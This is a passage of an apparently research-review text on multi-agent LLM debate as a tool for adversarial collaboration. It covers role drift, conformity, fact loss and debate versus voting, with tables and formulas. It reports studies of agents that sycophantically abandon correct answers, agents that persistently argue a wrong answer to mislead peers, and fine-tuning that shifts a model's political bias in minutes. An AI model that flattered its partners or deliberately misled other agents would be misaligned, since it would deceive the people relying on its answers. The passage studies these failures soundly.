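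In their last experiment, they tried to shift the model's underlying political bias. They asked an agent with a Republican identity 100 questions about politics, collected 20 answers to each, and trained Mistral 7B on the 2,000 answers. This extra training, called fine-tuning, changes the weights of an existing model, and here it took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. Then they repeated the debates with the original life stories. All three agents, including the Democrat, now rated climate change as less serious than before, and the ratings for illegal immigration went up. Fine-tuning on a Democrat's answers had the opposite effect.

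The researchers could also control the size of the shift. The table shows how seriously the Default agent rated racism in the final round of a debate and the model's score on MMLU, a common test of knowledge and problem solving. The rank, r, determines how many weights the fine-tuning can adjust. The last version went through a second stage of training to make it prefer Republican answers to Democratic ones.

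| Version of Mistral 7B | Default agent's rating of racism (0–10) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.4 | 59.0% |
| Fine-tuned, r = 16 | 5.1 | 57.6% |
| Fine-tuned, r = 64 | 4.3 | 56.3% |
| Fine-tuned, r = 128 | 2.5 | 54.3% |
| Fine-tuned, r = 256 | 1.9 | 48.6% |
| With second stage, r = 8 | 0.4 | 57.0% |

The researchers changed the weights and left the instructions alone, so this is the study's best evidence that the prior influences agents in their roles. It is weaker evidence about drift. On climate change the whole course of the ratings shifted, so the new weights may have changed how the agents played their parts from the start, as well as how their positions changed during the conversation.

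Taubenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's private ratings may not match its behaviour in conversation. Bandaru and colleagues worried instead that agents may amplify their own biases when they rate themselves, so they had a separate model score the public statements. They used five other models, including Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, and again found that Republican agents moved towards the Democrats while the Democratic and neutral agents stayed roughly where they were. The drift is therefore not just an effect of self-rating, although the scoring model may have had its own political leanings.

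Bandaru and colleagues had also interviewed the agents before the debates. Republican agents given detailed life stories answered in keeping with their role 89% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and on whether the story specified a gender. An agent can evidently stay in its role during an interview and still abandon its position in a debate. An operator who tests advocates only with single questions would miss this.

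Bandaru and colleagues also found that, on some topics, agents from the same party reinforced each other's views, as people do, so drift towards the prior is not inevitable. But when the researchers announced that a round would be the last, the Republican agents' positions changed more than anyone else's, on most topics towards the Democratic side. The researchers suspect that pressure to commit brings back the model's own leaning. If they are right, registering a prediction in an adversarial collaboration could have the same effect, because it requires the agent to commit.

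### Large differences between newer models

Ko and Geiping studied more recent models, mostly small, cheap versions of commercial ones. Two agents discussed a topic for 20 turns, one as Supporter and the other as Opposer. The 20 topics ranged from the death penalty to Pokémon GO. After each turn, the agents rated six statements on the topic from 1 to 5. Sometimes both agents ran on the same model and sometimes on different ones. Ko and Geiping also ran discussions without assigned sides to get each model's own leaning as a baseline.

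Models differed in how well they held an assigned position. Agents on Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral in both roles. Some GPT agents in the role of Opposer went further and became more supportive over the discussion. Grok 4.1 kept a strongly supportive stance throughout, but it also leaned towards support when it had no assigned side, so it might not stay firm in a role that went against its prior.

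The researchers also measured how far agents moved towards their partners in the content and style of their messages. They converted each message into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers computed so that similar texts get similar lists. Let s be the point where a model ends up after talking to a copy of itself, s′ the point where its partner ends up after talking to *its* own copy, and m the point where the model ends up when the two talk to each other. The pull towards the partner is then

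α = (m − s) · (s′ − s) / ‖s′ − s‖².

α measures how far a model moved towards its partner, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the whole way). The average α was 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which moved least, and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, which moved most. Most of the other models averaged between 0.4 and 0.6.

These numbers reflect how a model writes at least as much as the position it defends. Claude Haiku's partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation. Grok's messages grew more like its partners', but its ratings remained different from theirs. An operator who measured stance by the similarity of two agents' messages would therefore see agreement where there was none. Still, the debates became much more agreeable in tone. A judge model rated each message's agreement with the previous one on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last.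 Open rebuttals became less than half as common.

The wording of the roles may explain part of this. Each agent received a prompt saying that it "intrinsically" believed in a viewpoint, with some reasons and a request for thoughtful contributions to an online forum. The agents were not told to defend the viewpoint against objections or to keep it until the end, and a thoughtful forum participant might well concede points. The result therefore applies to positions assigned this loosely, and agents with stricter instructions could hold theirs better.

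Ricaud and Galushko found a different kind of failure in 40 sessions they ran in April 2026 with six model families. In each session, one model played all the characters, among them an Idealist, a Libertarian and a Communitarian, who drafted a constitution for a community of AI agents. Half the sessions included an authoritarian adversary called the Hegemon, which could consult three texts on authoritarian constitutions. The characters wrote proposals separately, commented on one another's, made final arguments and voted on the draft.

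With GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese developer Z-AI, the Hegemon voted against 94% of the provisions. With Mistral's model and with Elephant Alpha, whose developer is unknown, it voted for all of them. The average across all six model families was 25% against, so the Hegemons of the other three must also have approved most provisions between them. The Libertarian's votes also varied by model, with 37% against on Gemini and none on Elephant.

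Ricaud and Galushko traced the two compliant Hegemons' failure to their first proposals, which already looked like those of the cooperative characters. The agents wrote these proposals before they had seen anyone else's, so they had never taken up their assigned position, rather than giving in to the majority. Reminding an agent of its role halfway through a discussion might help against drift, but probably not here. To catch this failure, an operator has to read the advocate's first message, before any partner has replied.

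Ricaud and Galushko ran only two to four sessions with the Hegemon per family. An authoritarian is also a special case, because developers train models to be cooperative and harmless, which may interfere with playing a tyrant more than with defending an unpopular account of stomach ulcers. In the same study, the Secretary, a neutral character who counted the votes, got some of them wrong. An agent serving as arbiter could make the same mistake with registered predictions, so ordinary software should store them.

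### Arguing for and against the prior

Carro and colleagues gave their debaters much stricter instructions, forbidding them to concede or abandon their side. This hides any tendency to drift from the assigned position, but it still allows a test of how well a model argues for a position that conflicts with its prior.

The researchers began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The models tested were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered every question five times, with instructions to take a clear stance, and its most frequent answer counted as its prior. The researchers then reworded the questions and discarded those on which at least one model became inconsistent, which left 145.

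To see how stable the answers were, they also put each question to each model six times and calculated the entropy,

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k,

where p_k is the share of the answers in category k. There were three categories, one for each side and one for refusals to take a side. H is 0 when all six answers agree and reaches ln 3, about 1.10, when the three categories are equally common. A single deviating answer out of six gives 0.45, which was GPT-4o's worst result on any question. On its worst question, o3 reached 1.01, the value for a split of three, two and one. The averages lay between 0.011 and 0.021, so in nearly all cases a model gave the same answer six times.

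A stable answer may not amount to a belief, and Carro and colleagues call their own method relatively weak. Their selection of questions is also a problem, because by keeping only those on which all four models were consistent, they kept those on which the models' priors were firmest. Some of these are hardly dilemmas, such as whether a personal trainer should claim to have more certifications than he has. A question that needs an adversarial collaboration probably has more in common with the 155 questions they discarded.

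In the debates, each side had three turns of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decided which answer was right. The researchers expressed persuasiveness as an Elo rating, the system used for chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

When both sides wrote their arguments at the same time, o3 had a rating of +111, Claude Sonnet 4 +13, GPT-4o −35 and Gemini 2.0 Flash −88. The gap between o3 and Gemini implies that o3 should win 76% of their debates, and it won 80%.

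Carro and colleagues calculated two ratings for each model, one for debates in which it argued for its prior and one for debates in which it argued against it. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their priors, both in debates and when they faced no opponent and only had to answer the judge's questions. The size of the gap varied. In debates where the sides took turns, Claude Sonnet 4 was about as persuasive as o3 when both argued for their priors, but it ended up well behind overall because its persuasiveness fell more when it argued against its prior.

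It is less clear that the models argued better for their priors, because the judge may simply have agreed with those priors. For each question, the researchers measured how often the judge chose the same answer across all the debates, regardless of who was arguing. The figure was 77.7% without an opponent, 85.9% when the debaters took turns and 84.5% when they wrote at the same time. Given the number of trials per question, a judge that tossed a coin would score about 64%, 61% and 58%. The significance tests for debates written at the same time are also consistent with this explanation. They exclude ties, which left only 185 of a possible 870 match-ups (six pairs of models on 145 questions), and the judge would produce ties if it mostly picked the same answer regardless of who defended it.

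Carro and colleagues accept that the judge's prior played a substantial role, but they did not measure it. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems likely to have shared the debaters' priors on questions like the one about the personal trainer. If it shared them on most questions, the side that matched the prior would have won more often even with equally good arguments.

Another of their tests supports this suspicion. They gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments that a single model had written on the same question, one for that model's prior and one against it, without revealing which was which. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the prior as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. These arguments also attacked the opponent somewhat more. The researchers compare this to human liars, who have to work harder and so produce more elaborate stories, but doubt that the comparison carries over to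 models. A simpler explanation is that the less popular side of a question needs more support, so any competent advocate will supply more.

This result is fairly encouraging for adversarial collaboration. The data settle the dispute there, so it matters little if an advocate fails to persuade a judge, and each side needs an opponent that raises relevant objections and evidence. But a high rating for evidence does not establish that the evidence is true, and arguing about a moral dilemma differs considerably from objecting to a control condition. The result shows that a model can write a good case against its own prior when its instructions give it no other option.

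When the debaters took turns, the results were also biased toward the second speaker, who could answer the first speaker's latest argument and had the last word. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more than the 145 out of 290 debates expected by chance. If an arbiter model is to rule on a disputed design, the two advocates should therefore submit their arguments at the same time, which is easy for an operator to arrange.

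### When drift looks like learning

Drift sometimes leads an advocate to give up a false hypothesis, which is not a fault. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, found that groups of agents tended to reach a consensus in line with established science. This was a drawback for their purposes, because one can't use such agents to study why some people reject the consensus on climate change. When they instructed the agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing view, the groups split into camps.

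On a settled question, an agent that drifts to its prior will often end up with the right answer, and the transcript will look as if it had learned something. But the agents in these political debates ran no experiments and collected no data, so whatever moved them was already in the model or in their instructions. After Taubenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on a Republican's answers, its agents rated climate change as less serious, though the evidence about the climate had not changed. An agent therefore drifts towards the view its training favoured, even when that view is wrong.

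When a question is still open, nobody knows whether the model's prior is right. After Palmer's biopsies, for example, a model trained on the medical literature of 1975 would have a strong prior that stomach acid causes ulcers. If one agent running on that model were assigned the hypothesis that bacteria cause them and another the acid hypothesis, the advocate for bacteria might open with the sightings since 1875 and Lykoudis's patients. When its opponent brought up Palmer's thousand biopsies, the advocate would grant that they were hard to explain away. By the time the two registered their predictions, it might be proposing that bacteria play a minor part in a few cases. Each step would look reasonable to anyone who read the transcript. But the two predictions would be so similar that hardly any result could separate them, and neither agent would have had a reason to ask whether Palmer had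 used the wrong stain.

Before any data come in, an operator can test whether a shared prior is deciding the outcome by running the same discussion twice, with the roles exchanged the second time. Suppose a homogeneous pair settles on the acid hypothesis both times, whichever agent started with the bacterial one. This would suggest that the shared prior decided the outcome, but it would not prove it, since the arguments for acid might have been better on the evidence of the time. Either way, the operator would know that the agreement should not be counted as a result and that the bacterial hypothesis still needed a test.

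It would be safer to have each advocate write down its predictions before it reads anything from the other, and to have software lock them. Most of the movement in Taubenfeld and colleagues' debates came in the first round, so locking the predictions after that round would be too late. But then the two sides can no longer negotiate over which predictions to compare, which is how Kahneman and Hertwig arrived at the wording that divided them. They could still negotiate over the design once the predictions are fixed, but an advocate that has drifted by then may accept a design that doesn't test its own prediction fairly. And if an agent behaves like Mistral's Hegemon, which never took up its position, the software will only lock in two versions of the same hypothesis.

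## How agents in discussion come to agree too soon

Software can lock two advocates' predictions before they talk, but the advocates still have to discuss the design, and discussion can weaken their disagreement. Most of the evidence on how this happens comes from multi-agent debates in which nobody assigns the agents a side and the questions have known answers. Researchers can therefore count how often agents settle on a wrong answer, and can vary what the agents read to find out why.

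### One round, step by step

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple version of the procedure. Each agent answers a multiple-choice question with a letter and up to 100 words of reasoning. Software copies the replies into the other agents' contexts. In the next round, each agent gets the question again, with a request to use the other solutions as "additional advice", and gives a new answer. After a fixed number of rounds, the group's answer is either the most common one or one chosen by a judge.

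Suppose an agent answers B, reads two replies that argue for C, and then answers C. The transcript looks like persuasion, but the answer could have changed in at least four ways:

1. One of the replies contained a better argument, and the agent used it to correct a mistake.
2. Two agents had said C, and the agent followed the number, whatever their reasons.
3. The replies made the context longer, and the model became less reliable, as it might have with any other text of that length.
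4. The model would have changed its answer anyway. It picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on another occasion, and the request to answer again may itself prompt a change.

Debate is worthwhile only if agents change their answers because they have seen a better argument. Following the majority can be sensible when people have reached their answers independently, but copies of one model tend to share their mistakes. Confident wording can also sway an agent. To separate these causes, researchers can show an agent the others' answers without the reasons, give it unrelated text of similar length, or ask it again without showing it anything new.

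### How often the correct answer prevails

Yao and colleagues measured how debates end when the agents start out divided. They ran five-round debates between two or three agents on two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B. At any moment, the agents either all agree or do not, and at least one of them is right or none is. The interesting starting point is what they call positive disagreement (PD), where the agents disagree and at least one has the correct answer. The debate succeeds if it ends in positive agreement, with everyone on the correct answer. It fails if it ends in negative agreement (NA), where everyone agrees on a wrong answer, in negative disagreement (ND), where they give different wrong answers, or in continued positive disagreement. The disagreement collapse rate is the share of failures:

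DCR = |PD_start ∩ (NA_end ∪ ND_end ∪ PD_end)| / |PD_start|

For example, if the agents start out split on 30 questions, with one of them correct each time, and 12 of these end in correct agreement, the other 18 do not, so the rate is 18/30, or 60%.

The table shows the rates Yao and colleagues found, in percent. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU test.

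| Agents | CommonsenseQA, no judge | CommonsenseQA, judge | MMLU-Pro, no judge | MMLU-Pro, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 81.71 | 41.27 | 62.67 | 45.78 |
| Two Llama | 86.36 | 41.18 | 62.14 | 36.84 |
| Qwen and Llama | 80.41 | 35.51 | 55.31 | 41.59 |
| Three Qwen | 43.36 | 50.00 | 31.66 | 36.36 |
| Three Llama | 49.35 | 38.89 | 36.62 | 31.25 |

The worst figure, 86.36%, means that when one of two Llama agents started with the right answer to a CommonsenseQA question, the pair agreed on it only about one time in seven. Groups of three did much better without a judge, perhaps because two agents in some of these groups started with the correct answer.

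However, the rate counts lasting disagreement as a failure. In the example, the 18 failures might be 11 questions on which both agents ended up wrong and 7 on which they still disagreed. In an adversarial collaboration, those 7 would be the successes. Even the 12 correct agreements would be premature if no data had come in. The relevant figure there is the share of disagreements that ended before the test, here 23 out of 30. That share can't be calculated from the collapse rate alone, and some of the pairs behind the 86.36% may have held their positions.

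Using a judge removes this ambiguity, because the judge has to pick an answer and so every failure is a wrong decision. A judge that guessed at random between one right and one wrong answer would fail half the time. The judge in the two-agent debates failed in 36% to 46% of cases, so it gained only a little from reading the arguments.

Yao and colleagues attribute much of the collapse to sycophancy. They had another model, GPT-5-mini, rate how far each agent echoed the others, and this score correlated strongly (r = 0.902) with how often agents abandoned a correct position. But the rating instructions defined sycophancy partly as changing a response to match other agents without independent reasoning, so the two measures overlap and a strong correlation is unsurprising. The scores also rose in later rounds, so Yao and colleagues recommend stopping after two or three.

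Yao and colleagues then tried to control agreeableness directly, with eight instructions ranging from a "troublemaker", which puts accuracy above agreement, to a "peacemaker", which tries to please the other agents. Pairs of peacemakers generally did badly. The team concludes that mixing the two roles works best, and its three-agent debates on CommonsenseQA support this. But on the same test, the Qwen and Llama pair was most accurate with two troublemakers, scoring 82.06%, compared with 81.00% without special instructions and 85.50% for a single Qwen agent. For two Qwen agents, the best of 45 combinations beat the uninstructed pair by a quarter of a percentage point, which could easily be chance.

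The troublemaker also differs from an assigned advocate. It is instructed to be honest even if that means disagreeing, so it should concede when it finds the other side convincing, and two honest troublemakers could agree in the first round.

### Answers that change without an opponent

An agent's change of answer is evidence of conformity only if the agent would have kept its answer when left alone. To test whether it would have, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions to five GPT-4o agents. The agents disagreed on 1,048 questions, and the researchers had second-round answers for 1,040 of them, which gave 5,200 agent-question pairs. For each pair they ran three separate trials, all starting from the agent's first answer. The agent reconsidered the question without seeing anything from the others in one trial, saw their answers in another,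 and saw both their answers and their reasoning in the third.

Agents changed 36.98% of their answers when left alone, 46.85% when they saw the other answers, and 50.56% when they also saw the reasoning. Of the 2,436 changes agents made after seeing the other answers, more than half (1,342) occurred in combinations where the agent also changed its answer when left alone.

Hao and colleagues therefore counted a change as strict conformity only if the agent kept its answer when working alone but switched to another agent's answer after seeing it. This happened in 960 (29.30%) of the 3,277 combinations where the agent had kept its answer when working alone. In another 487, the agent switched only after also seeing the other agent's reasoning.

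Even the strict figure probably includes some random changes. An agent that kept its answer in one solitary trial might have changed it in a second, and the most likely alternatives were answers that other agents had already given. The definition also misses agents that conformed but happened to change their answers in the solitary trial too.

The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answer. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to "answer again" and 16.7% when asked to "reconsider". Stability varies widely between models. On the disputed MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.91% of its answers without seeing other agents' answers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer, 47.83%, when it could see them. To tell whether an advocate has given in to its opponent, an operator first needs to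 know how often that model changes its answers on its own.

Conformity sometimes helped. Of the 960 switches, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 exchanged one wrong answer for another. The results were slightly worse for the 487 switches that required reasoning, of which 146 corrected a wrong answer and 166 abandoned a correct one. Agents were somewhat more accurate on the disputed questions after seeing the reasoning (45.87%) than after reconsidering alone (42.17%), but group decisions did not improve. Majority votes over all 4,900 questions were 77.35% accurate under both procedures. Compared with solitary reconsideration, debate corrected 107 group answers and made another 107 wrong. It also used 57% more tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes.

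### The number of opponents and the quality of their arguments

Hao and colleagues also found that the number of agents on each side strongly affected whether an agent changed its answer. Among agents that started with the correct answer and kept it when alone, only 6.3% switched to a wrong one if three of the other four agents shared their answer. If none did, 68.4% switched, even though they saw no reasoning from the others. The researchers then chose four answers to show each of 250 agents that had answered wrongly. A single correct answer among the four had little influence, with 14.0% of the agents ending up correct, but two raised that to 61.2% and three to 89.2%.

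An adversarial collaboration between two agents has no majority, so it more closely resembles another experiment by the same researchers, in which an agent faced a single opponent. The context stated that the agent had already given the correct answer, and the opponent proposed a wrong one with different kinds of support. The table gives the percentage of 500 cases in which the agent adopted the wrong answer.

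| Support for the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| Generic text that solves nothing | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| A plausible argument about the question | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

Hao and colleagues chose questions on which reasoning had seemed to mislead GPT-4o, so its rates would be lower in an ordinary debate. Comparing the rates within each column is more informative. Compared with a bare claim, empty text that resembles reasoning made GPT-4o more likely to switch, DeepSeek less likely, and Qwen about as likely. A plausible wrong argument was the most persuasive for all three. An assigned advocate writes plausible arguments, so an opponent that is free to concede may often concede to a good case for a false hypothesis.

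When the researchers gave the agents most likely to switch an instruction to think independently, both harmful and helpful switches became less common, and accuracy did not measurably change.

### When the extra text does the damage

A debate also fills each agent's context with other agents' writing. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated the effect of having this extra text from the effect of its content. They gave groups of ten identical agents, running on small models, problems from GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers. After three rounds, they took each group's most common final answer. In debate, each agent revised its answer after reading the other nine agents' reasoning about the same problem. In a second condition, it read reasoning about unrelated problems, and in a third it saw only its own previous answer. The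 table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Single agent, one attempt | Group, own answer only | Group, unrelated reasoning | Group, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 39.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 20.7 |

Ministral's accuracy fell 17 percentage points when it read unrelated reasoning, and about 11 more when the reasoning concerned the problem at hand. Most of the apparent harm from bad influence therefore came from the extra text. In debate, Ministral agents gave up a correct answer 70.0% of the time. Nothing similar happened to the other two models. Qwen did best with the unrelated reasoning, perhaps because it contained useful arithmetic steps, as Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest. Ministral also did well with unrelated reasoning on a second set of questions, about science, logic and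 accounting, so the effect of the extra text depends on both the model and the task.

The clearest case of agreement without improvement came from the same questions. On average, 90.1% of the Qwen agents in a group gave the same answer after debate, compared with 81.7% when they worked alone, but the group's accuracy was lower, at 60.7% rather than 66.7%. An operator who took agreement as a sign of quality would have chosen debate, even though it was less accurate and used almost three times as many tokens.

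Bertalanič and Fortuna argue that groups also fail to use knowledge their members have, because some agent often has the right answer when the vote goes to a wrong one. Groups of Ministral agents contained a correct answer on 53.0% of the GSM-Hard problems but chose it on only 20.7%. Lucky guesses can't easily explain this gap, because the answers are large numbers. The argument is weaker for the multiple-choice questions, because ten agents guessing at random among four options would include the right one 94% of the time.

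### Why discussion may leave the average answer no better

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical argument that is consistent with debates spoiling about as many answers as they correct. In its model, an agent's belief consists of one positive number for each possible answer, α₁ to α_K. These numbers act as counts of evidence already seen, like the α and β of Zollman's scientists. The agent gives answer k with probability α_k/S, where S is the sum of the numbers. It then reads n answers and adds 1 to α_k each time the answer is k.

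Let answer 1 be the correct one, so that the agent's belief in it is p = α₁/S. If c of the n answers are correct, the new belief is

p′ = (α₁ + c) / (S + n).

Now assume that the agents whose answers it reads have, on average, the same belief p. Then the expected number of correct answers among the n is pn. Since α₁ = pS, the expected new belief is

(pS + pn) / (S + n) = p.

An agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. For example, an agent with α₁ = 3 and α₂ = 2 has a belief of 0.6 in the correct answer. If it reads five answers and three are correct, as expected, its belief stays at 6/10. If all five are correct, its belief rises to 8/10, and if only one is, it falls to 4/10. The belief can rise or fall in a single debate, but its average over many debates stays the same.

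The agent's belief still becomes harder to change, because S has grown from 5 to 10 in the example. The agent treats every round of answers as fresh evidence, although the other agents have only read the same question and one another's replies. Agents in this model therefore grow more certain without learning anything about the question, much as in premature convergence.

Voting improves the result and needs no discussion. If five independent agents each have a 60% chance of being right on a two-option question, the majority is right 68% of the time. Discussion can remove this advantage by making the answers depend on one another. When Choi and colleagues gave 100 arithmetic problems to five Qwen2.5-7B agents, a vote on their first answers was right 99% of the time, but a vote after two rounds of debate was right 76% of the time.

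Across seven tests, voting averaged 76.91% with this model, and the best form of debate averaged 73.77%. Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for most of the gains attributed to debate. But the average depends heavily on the two tests of arithmetic and school mathematics. Two rounds of debate did slightly better than voting on four of the other five tests and tied with it on the fifth.

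The assumption that agents count answers and ignore reasons is the most open to challenge. If good arguments spread correct answers more easily than wrong ones, discussion would raise the average belief in the truth. Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round, as the model predicts. The GPT-4o results are a little more favourable to debate. After adjusting for how many agents shared the original answer, Hao and colleagues found that 40.42% of agents with a wrong answer adopted a correct one when they could, while 32.09% of those with a correct answer adopted a wrong one. But the difference was just as large when agents saw the answers without any reasoning, so the arguments do not seem to have produced it. Agents may hold wrong answers less firmly than correct ones.

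Choi and colleagues also tried using the answer key to lock in any correct answer an agent gave. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic rose from 50.00% to 68.25%. Nobody can do this when the answer is unknown, but the result suggests that the discussions lacked information from outside the conversation, which the experiment is supposed to provide in an adversarial collaboration.

### Facts that disappear as positions merge

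In the studies described so far, the agents chose their own answers. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, assigned their agents opening positions, which makes theirs the closest of these studies to an adversarial collaboration. They used 710 moral disputes from an internet forum and 1,044 controversial news stories, each with a yes-or-no question. GPT-5 broke each story into short factual statements and marked those that could affect the answer as critical. The researchers gave each agent only some of the facts and assigned it an opening answer of "yes" or "no". The agents could change their answers during the three rounds of discussion that followed, but were asked to retain their facts and details.

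To measure what survived, Wan and colleagues compared the set X of facts the agents had at the start with the set Y of facts in their messages, using the Jaccard index:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

This index is the number of facts that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in at least one, so 1 means the sets are identical. For a group of GPT-4.1 agents discussing the news, the index for critical facts fell from 1.00 to 0.66 after one round and 0.32 after three. A typical story had eight critical facts, and by the end the agents together mentioned fewer than three. Groups of Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 agents kept more, ending at 0.65 and 0.72.

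Rewriting alone caused part of this loss. When GPT-4.1 agents revised their messages three times without reading anyone else's, the index fell by 19.2 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 67.8 points in discussion. The index exaggerates the loss for individual agents, which appears even larger. An agent that keeps all five of its facts and learns three more from the others scores only 5/8.

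The set-up also made lost facts hard to recover. In later rounds, each agent received its own previous message and those of the others, but the instructions did not repeat its original facts, so a fact that every agent left out in the same round was gone. Each agent also had to fit its view into a single paragraph, and GPT-4.1, which lost the most facts, wrote the shortest summaries of the three models in a separate test. Some of the loss may therefore come from this format.

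The facts that survived were more general than those that disappeared. In the ulcer example, the statement that a large biopsy study had found no bacteria would probably survive, but the name of the stain Palmer used might not. An advocate for bacteria would then lose the one detail that could lead to a better test. GPT-5 judged that the facts remaining after three rounds gave a misleading picture of the story in 58.4% of the news cases and 64.5% of the moral disputes, about twice as often as after the first round.

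The agents' positions converged, often on the answer the model gave when asked directly. The majority position matched that answer in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, the topic and who could read whose messages. A random choice would match about half the time, so this suggests a moderate pull towards the model's prior. It could also mean that the group and the single model responded to the same facts.

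In a further test, Wan and colleagues told agents to give up their original view only if the evidence against it was overwhelming. The agents' positions stayed much further apart, but they lost almost as many facts as before. An operator who saw the two sides still disagreeing could fail to notice that both had lost track of what the dispute was about.

### What carries over to assigned advocates

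Most of these studies bear on assigned advocates only indirectly. An agent that can answer freely has no reason to keep a position it doubts, but an advocate is instructed to defend its position. The studies also usually asked questions with known answers, so giving up a wrong answer counted as success, whereas an adversarial collaboration starts with a question whose answer nobody knows yet. Many of the models were small or, like GPT-4o, no longer new, and current models may be less easily swayed.

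The effect of numbers should matter less in a pair than in a group, though it could return if an operator adds more agents or asks a panel to settle the design. In Choi and colleagues' model, even a single opponent affects an agent's beliefs. Suppose one advocate starts with a belief of 9/10 in the acid hypothesis and the other with 1/10, each with S = 10. If both count their own answer and the other's as evidence, their expected beliefs move to 10/12 and 2/12 after one round, and to 19/30 and 11/30 after ten, even though neither has offered an argument or seen any data.

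An advocate should not treat its opponent's stance as evidence, because an opponent told to support the acid hypothesis would support it whether or not it was true. The opponent's arguments may still be informative. An operator might hide the opponent's instructions so that the advocate doesn't dismiss those arguments as role-play, but then the advocate may mistake the stance for evidence. None of these studies tested which risk is greater. One compromise would be to tell both advocates that their positions were assigned and ask them to assess each argument on its merits.

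An advocate asked to judge something more than once, such as whether a control condition is fair, will probably sometimes change its answer by chance. Assigning it a role may make its answers more stable, but does not remove the model's randomness. Before treating a change as a concession, the operator could ask the advocate the same question several times without the opponent's latest message. If it accepts the control condition in a third of those trials, its acceptance after reading the message is weak evidence that the opponent's argument persuaded it.

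The loss of facts is the finding most likely to transfer to agents assigned rival hypotheses, since Wan and colleagues' agents had assigned opening positions, different information and contested questions, and stubborn agents lost facts too. This loss is also fairly easy to guard against. Wan and colleagues suggest a shared record of the evidence. Software could return the full list of facts and unresolved objections to both advocates' contexts before every round, so a detail like Palmer's stain would remain available even if neither had mentioned it for some time.

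## Confident partners and agents that never concede

A shared record gives both advocates the same facts, but each still has to decide how much weight to give the other's latest message. Some agents give way to a partner that sounds certain, whether or not it is right. Others never give way, and an operator worried about early agreement may forbid an advocate to concede. The ban keeps the disagreement going, but nobody can learn anything from the advocate's persistence.

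### One participant that is certain and wrong

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, studied debates in which one participant committed to a wrong answer and expressed no doubt. Three agents answered a question separately, then revised their answers four times after reading one another's replies. In some groups, all three agents used the same model. In others, the third agent used a different model and either answered honestly or insisted on a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the agents using the original model in the first and last rounds.

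| Original model and task | All on the same model | With an honest newcomer | With a committed wrong newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 44.3 → 41.8 | 43.8 → 71.1 | 43.7 → 21.8 |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 75.8 → 74.8 | 75.9 → 81.4 | 76.5 → 74.5 |
| Llama 1B, school mathematics | 41.8 → 40.1 | 42.5 → 43.7 | 42.2 → 33.2 |

The wrong newcomer reduced the larger Llama model's accuracy by half and the small one's by about a fifth. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell two points, compared with one point among copies of itself. It could solve three-quarters of these problems alone, so it could probably often detect the newcomer's mistake. But it could still be misled. Nilayam and colleagues looked at science questions that all the honest GPT-4.1 agents had answered correctly at first. At least one of these agents ended up wrong on 0.4% of the questions when the whole group was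 honest, and on 7.3% when another GPT-4.1 agent insisted on a wrong answer.

In their first revision, the larger Llama agents changed 42.2% of their answers after reading an honest newcomer and 44.2% after reading a wrong one. The changes led to a wrong answer 35.2% of the time in the honest case and 90.0% in the other. Someone who saw only that an agent had changed its answer would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the newcomer was honest.

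With GPT-4.1, Nilayam and colleagues also varied how elaborate the argument for the wrong answer was, but this made no consistent difference. This result may hold only for mathematics, where a capable model can check the answer itself. Answers to research questions can rarely be checked this way.

Including an honest agent that ran on a different model seemed to protect a group that already contained a wrong participant. In the Llama groups, the share of initially correct questions on which an honest agent ended up wrong fell from 30.8% to 6.1% when OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was included. However, the comparison counted gpt-oss-120b among the honest agents, and it was better at these problems, so some of the improvement may reflect that model keeping its own correct answers.

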